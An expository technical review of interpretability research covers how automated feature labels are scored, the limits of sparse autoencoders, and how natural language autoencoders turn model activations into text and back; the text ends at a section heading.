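*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues) treats a label as a rule for sorting text into excerpts that activate a feature and excerpts that don't. Detection tests this rule directly by asking a model which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. Each method costs at most a fifth as much as simulation.

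Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Simulation and fuzzing both depend on finding the right tokens, while detection depends on recognising the right kind of excerpt.

The disagreements can help diagnose a label. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The model could recognise the marked verbs, but such verbs appear in most sentences, so the label was little help in predicting which excerpts would activate the feature. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising that a marked web address fits the label is much easier than predicting which parts of the address activate the feature.

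Paulo and colleagues also used these scores to compare labels based on the strongest excerpts with labels based on the whole range of activations. For one feature, the explainer was given only the top excerpts and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, with a detection accuracy of 0.74. Given excerpts from the whole range, it wrote a clumsier label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and accuracy rose to 0.93. But weaker activations can also obscure a pattern. For another feature, the explainer used the top excerpts to write a clear label about food and leftovers, which had an accuracy of 0.89. With the wider sample, it wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

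Detection and fuzzing do not solve the problem of broad labels, because the excerpts where the feature is inactive are usually chosen at random. EleutherAI acknowledges this and proposes using excerpts that activate similar features as harder counterexamples. Balanced accuracy, a common way to summarise both scores, also fails the extra-labels test.

Fuzzing also has the weakness that a scorer can do well without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, in which the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in silent excerpts and 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 when given the number of marks in the silent excerpts. Without that number, a rule based on the marks alone still reached 0.90. The language models that read the labels averaged 0.84.

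In Chen's sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations. Assigning every token the true mean activation of its excerpt would have scored 0.29. No simulator has those means in advance, but the comparison shows how high a simulator could score by distinguishing active excerpts from silent ones, without identifying which tokens matter.

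A scorer doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is in the data. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing excerpts without the telltale marks, one of the original scoring models did almost exactly as well as before. On new text cut at random positions, a commercial scoring model used as a simulator averaged a correlation of 0.33 when given the real labels and 0.01 when given labels shuffled between features, so it clearly used the labels' content. Chen doesn't find that published rankings of features are wrong, but recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the label.

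Findings also differ on how reliable fuzzing is. Paulo and colleagues found that it matched human ratings of labels better than simulation or detection did. Van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable under every condition they tried, including paraphrases of the same label, and found detection the most stable of four scores. Both findings can be right, because a score can match human ratings across a wide range of labels and still be too noisy to judge any single label.

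### Effects on the model's output

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a neuron fires may tell us little about how the neuron affects the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers rerun that prompt but replace a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for its answer, the answer should change to 2001.

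They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer this way, as expected if the model spreads a concept over many neurons. So they also swapped sets of neurons, selected by their labels and simulation scores, by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words, or at random. On most tasks, sets selected by label had about as much effect as random sets, though they did somewhat better for numbers. Sets selected by their activations had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which neurons were influential, at least on these tasks.

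Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring to grade labels for effects on output. They change a feature's activation while the target model writes, then show the text to another model and measure how much more likely it makes the label:

score = average of [log P(label | text with the change) − log P(label | ordinary text)]

A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat the same few words, and that output is easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they alter the model's next-token predictions. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation across features, so a feature with a poor label for its inputs may still have a clear effect on the output.

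Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, labeled features by their effects on the model's output. One of their methods applies the model's output layer directly to a feature's direction to find the tokens it promotes most. Another amplifies the feature and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then writes a label from either list.

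They used two tests to compare these with labels based on text that activates the feature. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge received one set of texts written with the feature amplified and two sets written with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the label.

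Labels from activating text usually scored higher on the input test, and labels from output tokens usually scored higher on the output test, often by large margins. Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been selected by simulation score, had the best result of any method on the input test, at about 90%, but did worse than the output-based labels on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results. *FADE* (2025), which measures a feature's causal role separately from how well its label predicts activations, found that methods relying on one measure, such as simulation, often gave incomplete or misleading descriptions.

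Output-based labels can also help when no text in a large collection activates a feature, which leaves its simulation score undefined. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for such features, using the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses and labels based on those tokens. The prompts activated 62% of these features in the stream of activations that runs between layers, but only 9% of those inside the layers.

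They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, the output label either was more general or described a different aspect of the same feature. One feature in their study fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label about business competition could predict the feature's activations very well without giving a reader reason to expect the word "war".

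## Does low error show that a sparse autoencoder found the model's own features?

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better units. An SAE's reconstruction error is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether the target model uses the features in the SAE's dictionary.

### A sum of directions as an explanation

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, because each concept has its own direction and only a few are present at once. An activation would then be the sum of the directions for those few concepts, each multiplied by a strength.

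An SAE tries to undo this sum. Its encoder reads an activation *h* and computes a strength *zᵢ* for every feature. The strengths are never negative and nearly all are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *dᵢ* by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector *b*:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

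average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The directions must have length 1, because longer directions would allow smaller strengths and so a lower penalty for the same reconstruction. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty. Instead, it keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

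The active features are the explanation. For example, an SAE might rebuild an activation on the word "Paris" as 4 × "capital cities" + 2 × "France" + 1 × "start of a sentence". The decoder uses only the features' directions and strengths, so the error would be the same if every label were wrong. Labels need separate tests, such as simulation or detection.

### Variance explained and loss recovered

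Researchers usually report two scores. One is FVE, and the other is loss recovered, which measures how well the target model still works when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. A language model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss recovered compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by replacing the activations with zeros:

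loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 11 and the loss with the SAE is 3.4. The SAE has recovered 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%, even though the rise of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by about a third on geometric average. Zeros do so much damage that almost any sensible reconstruction scores well. The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token, so the way the model spreads probability over the other tokens can change a lot without affecting the score.

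A stricter test uses KL divergence, which measures how much the whole set of next-token probabilities changes. In 2024, Wes Gurnee used it to compare SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions much more than the random points did, which suggested that SAE errors fall in especially harmful directions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with uniformly random errors. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random error mostly misses the directions that matter. They built random errors from the differences between pairs of realistic activations instead. The gap between SAE errors and random errors mostly closed with this baseline, though the result varied by layer.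 SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other realistic errors, but two errors of equal size can still affect the model very differently.

An SAE can also do well on one score and poorly on the other. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output, generally have a high reconstruction error but a low KL divergence.

### What the SAE leaves out

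The part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild contains structure as well as noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from the original activations. A linear function often predicted about half of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with predictions typically accounting for 70% to 95% of its variation.

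Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear function could not predict also stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary may never capture it. When the researchers put this part of the error into the model, the loss rose in proportion to the error's size. An FVE of 0.85 is an average, and the unexplained 15% may be concentrated in the contexts someone wants to understand.

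### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show which features a model uses. Suppose a model has one direction, (1, 0), for words that start with S and another, (0, 1), for the word "short". The second never appears without the first, because "short" starts with S. Dictionary A contains the model's two directions, while dictionary B contains (1, 0) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71).

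| Word | Activation | Strengths in dictionary A | Strengths in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tree" | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so they get the same FVE and the same loss recovered, which depend only on the rebuilt vector. The sparsity penalty does differ, but it is lower for dictionary B, the wrong one. On "short", the strengths add up to 2 in dictionary A and 1.41 in dictionary B. Someone reading dictionary B would find a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't fire on "short".

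*A is for Absorption* (2024) produced this problem in a trained SAE. The researchers generated activations from four known features and trained an SAE on them with a dictionary of four. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged their directions, as in dictionary B.

Even with the penalty, different dictionaries can score equally well. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves both the average error and the average penalty unchanged. This matters for real models because some of their concepts seem to lie on circles and other curved shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that an SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of directions that together span it, or with many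 features that each cover one region.

Larger synthetic tests show that SAEs with about the same error can recover very different shares of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and the right level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE reached an FVE of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

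### Different features from different random seeds

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, but researchers can at least check whether repeated training finds the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

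Reconstruction error barely changes when the seed changes. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, one type of SAE had an average FVE of 0.852 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

Many of the unshared features had convincing labels. One in the Pythia SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

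Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that about half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run, as if each SAE had divided the same region differently. In a synthetic test, features with their own directions reappeared almost every time, while those confined to a shared plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

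The features became less reproducible as error fell. When the researchers let TopK SAEs use 80 active features instead of 32, the fraction of variance explained rose from 0.86 to 0.90, while the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%.

More training data improves both reconstruction and the match between features, but at very different rates. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the loss-based reconstruction score was already close to the reference. But in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference at that point, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Stopping training when the reconstruction looked good would therefore give a very different dictionary from the reference.

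Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two training runs will converge on the same features if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions share the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether ordinary SAEs meet such conditions. Even if they do, the theorem only guarantees that the SAEs agree with each other. In the example of "short", every run could learn dictionary B. A stable feature may therefore still be a merged one, although an unstable feature is a poor candidate for one of the model's own units.

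### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but were further apart in the smallest models. FVE was also often similar for the two versions. Loss recovered means little for a random model, because its predictions are terrible with or without the SAE.

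The labels may still have been right, because even a random network turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find an easily labeled feature for "trainers" or "papers". To check for such single-word features, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The researchers claim only that the average label score can't show that SAEs learned something from training, not that they learned nothing.

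Comparing autoencoders trained with different seeds can reveal this difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a random version, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though labels could still get high detection scores.

### Testing features by intervention

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the real test of a feature is how changing it affects the model's output. If strengthening a feature labelled "France" makes the model write about France, the feature can at least be used to steer the model, even if another SAE would have divided the space differently. Leask and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They found that features in large SAEs can often be broken down into combinations of features from smaller ones, but argue that SAEs may still be useful.

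*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering a model's output towards a concept, found that prompting and fine-tuning did better than SAEs, partly because the SAE features were poorly labelled. Another reason, according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is that the features that best detect a concept in the input are often not the ones that best produce it in the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised method to select and label features, and came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning. These SAEs therefore do contain features that steer well, but finding them took information that reconstruction error doesn't provide.

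Intervention tests also need baselines. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs whose feature directions were fixed at random values, and others whose directions could move only a limited distance from random starting values. One of their tests takes a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and copies selected feature strengths from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

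| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | FVE | Detecting a concept with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The SAE with restricted directions matched the fully trained one at editing, and its labels scored nearly as well (0.88 compared with 0.90). But training could have moved its random starting directions a good way towards real features. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point. The SAE with completely fixed directions avoids this problem, and it was clearly worse at editing.

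FVE separated the trained SAEs from the restricted ones more reliably than the other scores did, so very poor reconstruction is a good reason to distrust a dictionary. But when several SAEs all reconstruct reasonably well, the error may be little help in choosing one for interventions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma 3 1B and tested how well the effects of changing individual features predicted the effect of changing several together. Across three tasks, the correlations between reconstruction error and two measures of failed prediction were all between −0.11 and 0.03.

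## How is an activation turned into text and back?

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer writes a short English explanation of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made both parts from copies of the target model. Each NLA covers a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. A sparse autoencoder instead rebuilds an activation from the strengths of a set of directions, which someone labels in words afterwards.

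### From an activation to a paragraph

A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token of its input. An embedding contains as many numbers as an activation in a later layer, so an activation can take its place.

The verbalizer's prompt is always the same. It tells the model that it is a meticulous AI researcher, asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, and includes a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The verbalizer then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same activation can produce different explanations.

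Before inserting the activation, the researchers rescale it to a fixed length. For open models, this length is much greater than that of a typical embedding. Their rule of thumb is the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the layers that can interpret it, but they haven't studied this carefully. Rescaling also removes the original length, so an explanation can reflect only the activation's direction.

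### From the paragraph back to an activation

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer under study. Its prompt presents the explanation as a text to be summarised and ends with a tag that opens the summary. The researchers take the activation *a* at the last token of this prompt and compute

ĥ = Wa + c

where the matrix *W* and the vector *c* are learned during training. A calculation of this form is called an affine map. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it corrects for a mismatch between two situations. The activation *a* is the model's state after reading a description inside a fixed prompt, while the original activation *h* is its state while reading the original text. These states lie in different regions of the activation space, and the map carries one region into the other.

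### What the loss requires

Both parts train on the same loss, the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(· | h)

Here *z* is an explanation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The average runs over activations from a large body of text and over the explanations the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1 before computing the distance.

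The loss doesn't measure whether the explanation is readable or true, because the explanation appears in the formula only as the reconstructor's input. If the verbalizer wrote in a cipher that the reconstructor had learned, the loss would be no higher than for plain English.

The verbalizer could also lower the loss by copying the input, since the reconstructor could then process the original text again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit explanations to fewer than 500 tokens and take activations from longer texts, so the verbalizer can't copy everything. Its explanations still sometimes quote sentences from the input.

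### Why the two parts learn differently

The reconstructor outputs a list of numbers that changes smoothly with its weights, so calculus gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Training moves each weight a small step in that direction. This is ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and activations as targets.

The same approach fails for the verbalizer because its output is text. A small change in its weights makes "rabbit" slightly more or less likely, but a sampled word is either "rabbit" or something else. The reconstruction error therefore can't be traced back through the words to the verbalizer's weights.

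Reinforcement learning gets around this by scoring complete explanations and making the better ones more likely. With the negative of the squared error as the reward *r*, the average reward for an activation is the sum of AV(z | h) × r(h, z) over all possible explanations. The verbalizer's weights affect only the probabilities in this sum. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

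gradient of the average reward = average of [ r(h, z) × gradient of log AV(z | h) ]

The right-hand side can be estimated from a few sampled explanations, given each one's reward and its probability under the verbalizer. The estimate requires no gradient through the reconstructor, which stays fixed during the step and is used only to score the explanations.

### One training step

Suppose a batch includes an activation from a passage about arrests at the Korean royal court in 1519. The verbalizer writes four explanations, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector. The errors are as follows (the numbers and explanations are invented).

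| Explanation, shortened | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle of a Korean royal court, officials under arrest | 0.10 | −0.10 | +1.09 |
| Chronicle of a Korean royal court, mentions King Sejong | 0.14 | −0.14 | +0.65 |
| Formal historical prose | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Recipe for a winter soup | 0.34 | −0.34 | −1.53 |

For their open-model NLAs, the researchers used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each explanation with others for the same activation. The advantage is

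(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward here is −0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.092, so the first explanation has an advantage of 0.10 / 0.092, or 1.09. The update makes explanations with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Comparing within a group matters because some activations are harder to reconstruct than others, so an error of 0.14 might be excellent for one activation and poor for another.

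Suppose the passage never mentions King Sejong. The second explanation still has a positive advantage, because its reward is above the group's average. The reward applies to the explanation as a whole, so the update makes the false name more likely along with the accurate description of the court.

The reconstructor takes one regression step on the same batch, which moves its output for each of the four texts, including the soup recipe, closer to the original activation. One step changes little, but over many batches the reconstructor learns which activations tend to go with which kinds of text, whether or not the text is accurate.

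Real batches are much larger. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the baseline NLA for Qwen3-8B, an open model, was trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 256 and groups of eight explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the negative error with the negative logarithm of the error. In the example, this changes the advantages to 1.27, 0.54, −0.44 and −1.38, so the best explanation is rewarded more and the worst is penalized less. They introduced the logarithm to handle a few unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, but they now rescale all activations, so it is no longer needed for that. In informal experiments, removing it slowed training but made the explanations substantially better written and more coherent at the same fraction of variance explained (FVE), even though both rewards rank explanations in the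 same order.

### The warm start

Training is unstable if both parts begin as plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never received a later layer's activation in place of a word, so its first explanations are nonsense. In early experiments without preparation, some runs produced garbled text even as FVE rose.

The researchers therefore begin with supervised training on example explanations. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then describes each truncated passage. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

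Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" when the text ends. The final feature has to describe the very end of the text. They write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because they want the verbalizer to start close to its eventual task.

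One sample passage describes the Korean arrests of 1519 and breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". In describing it, Claude notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing, that the passage is written in the style of a formal historical chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow, probably with quoted dialogue.

Claude is given the passage but not the activation, so its descriptions are educated guesses about what a model might be computing. The verbalizer learns to reproduce these guesses. When a finished NLA produces a description in which a phrase "requires" some continuation, that wording may come from Claude's style and match nothing in the activation. The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases. They tried to reduce these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats, which gave Claude less reason to speculate about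 an assistant's thoughts, but they did not study the problem carefully.

### The penalty for drifting away

The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, but reinforcement learning could still wear it away. A second term in the verbalizer's training discourages this. It uses KL divergence, which here measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities have moved since the warm start:

penalty = β × average of [ log AV(z | h) − log AV₀(z | h) ]

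AV₀ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is larger when the current verbalizer assigns an explanation a much higher probability than AV₀ does.

Suppose a string of odd fragments gives an error of 0.08, while an ordinary explanation gives 0.10. If the current verbalizer is 20 times as likely as AV₀ to write the fragments, the difference in log probability is about 3. With β at 0.01, the fragments cost 0.03, which outweighs their advantage of 0.02 in reconstruction. The ordinary explanation costs nothing if it is equally likely under both versions. (The example uses the plain error as the reward and leaves out the group scaling.)

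The penalty keeps the text close to what the verbalizer would have written after the warm start, which helps keep it fluent but does not directly make it more accurate. For example, if AV₀ was already likely to mention King Sejong when describing an activation from a Korean chronicle, the false name carries no penalty.

### Results and cost

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

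Developers have reported similar scores for open models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, by kitft, reports an FVE of 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured on the kind of text used for training. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports that FVE for the larger Qwen3.6-27B rose from 53% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 78% after 800 steps. These scores can't be ranked reliably, because FVE depends on how the mean baseline is computed. According to the notes to another replication, *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a different method would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points.

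For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Using the finished NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full.

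### A real explanation

In one demonstration, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and explained the activation at the line break after it. The explanation has five snippets. The first, headed "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern", describes the text as "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit". The middle three describe informal children's verse, amateur writing and a familiar type of joke. The last describes the final token as "rabbit" followed by a new line.

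The word "rabbit" had not yet appeared in the couplet, but the model went on to end the second line with "a starving rabbit", so the explanation had correctly identified the coming rhyme. It misidentified the final token, since the first line ends with "grab it". It also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

Much of the explanation's form comes from the warm start. Claude was told to list four or five features and to make the final item about the end of the text, and was encouraged to quote examples. The explanation follows this format closely, even where its details are wrong.

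### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers had trained autoencoders with language in the middle long before anyone applied them to a model's activations. Miao and Blunsom (2016), in *Language as a Latent Variable*, trained one to shorten sentences. One network turned a sentence *s* into a shorter version *c*, and another tried to rebuild the original from it. They maximised

average of log p(s | c) − λ × KL divergence between q(c | s) and p(c)

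The first term rewards reconstruction. In the second, *q* is the network that writes the short version and *p* is a language model trained on ordinary sentences, so the penalty favours natural-sounding text. The reconstruction half is trained with ordinary gradients and the shortening half with reinforcement learning. Training subtracts a learned baseline from each reward to make the learning signal less noisy, much as GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

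Miao and Blunsom ran into two problems that the NLA researchers also met later. The shortening network had trouble producing sensible text early in training, so they added supervised training on pairs of sentences and headlines. The penalty also favoured very short outputs. If these contained too little information, the reconstructing network could learn to rely on the words it had already produced instead of on the short version. Miao and Blunsom reduced the penalty's weight λ to 0.1 to limit this.

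During training without labels, one of their safeguards was to restrict the short version to words from the original sentence, so it couldn't introduce a new name. This safeguard has no obvious equivalent for activations, because an activation doesn't come with a list of permitted words.

According to the acknowledgements in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed an architecture called a Consistency Lens in 2023, which was similar to the NLA. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's method independently while on a fellowship at the company, and Roger contributed ideas early in the project.

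Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and described it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation. Cycle consistency is an idea from translation, where text translated into another language and back should be close to the original.

Chalnev worked with the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and limited each description to 128 tokens. His warm start used about 50,000 examples. Some came from *LatentQA*, which pairs activations with open-ended questions and answers, and others asked the verbalizer to predict the words around an activation. He then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions per activation, scoring each by the cosine similarity between its reconstruction and the original activation. His KL penalty compared the text with what the original language model would write without seeing the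 activation. Like Miao and Blunsom's, it favoured ordinary-looking text, while Anthropic's penalty favours the explanation the warm-started model would have given for that activation.

The reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. In a pool of 1,000 activations, the one closest to a reconstruction was the correct one 95.7% of the time. But the descriptions often got details wrong. For a story in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

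Chalnev also tested whether the descriptions contained the answers to simple arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =". For problems with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions gave the right answer, and only about half contained the correct first digit. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, identified the first digit every time, so the activations contained that digit even when the verbalizer's descriptions did not.

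He judged the descriptions to be often plausible but very lossy, and "usually guesses about the context surrounding the activation". He argued that the reward encourages such guesses. The reconstructor is an adapted copy of the target model, so text that resembles the original input tends to put it into a similar state. The verbalizer can also do its own reasoning. If it works out from an activation that the input was a maths problem, it might solve the problem while writing the description, and a reader couldn't tell whether the target model had already found the answer.

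This verdict applies to an early system with short descriptions. Chalnev suspected that the warm-up mattered a lot. He reasoned that if the verbalizer starts by guessing the original text, later training will reinforce that habit, whereas starting with descriptions might reinforce describing. Anthropic's warm start uses descriptions, but Claude wrote them from the original text, so they also train the verbalizer to infer what the text was about.

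## Does better reconstruction make the text more informative?

The training reward depends only on reconstruction, so an NLA could get better at rebuilding activations while a reader learned nothing more from its explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations become more informative as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rises.

### Scores that rise during training

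Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations around information they expected the activations to encode. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes one in which the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marks the correct option throughout some transcripts and a wrong option throughout others. The evaluation measures how accurately the explanations report whether the square marks correct or wrong options.

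The researchers ran the evaluations throughout NLA training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scores improved across the evaluations as FVE rose, although some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose only from 83% to 86%. This may be because the activations lacked the remaining information, the test was noisy, or the information was hard to put into words.

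FVE is less useful for comparing the NLAs of different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, but it scored highest on four of the five evaluations. Opus 4.6 is the most capable of the three target models, so its activations may contain more of the information being tested.

FVE and the scores both rise during training, so these curves can't show that better reconstruction caused the improvement. The researchers also took Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four points in training and fine-tuned them into activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation. All of them did better than an oracle made directly from Opus 4.6. But the one made from a verbalizer with only the warm start sometimes did better than those made from verbalizers that also had reinforcement learning. A simpler preparation, in which the model learned to reproduce the text just before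 an activation, was often about as good and took less compute. So better reconstruction doesn't reliably produce a better starting point for other ways of reading activations.

### Information that the text doesn't contain

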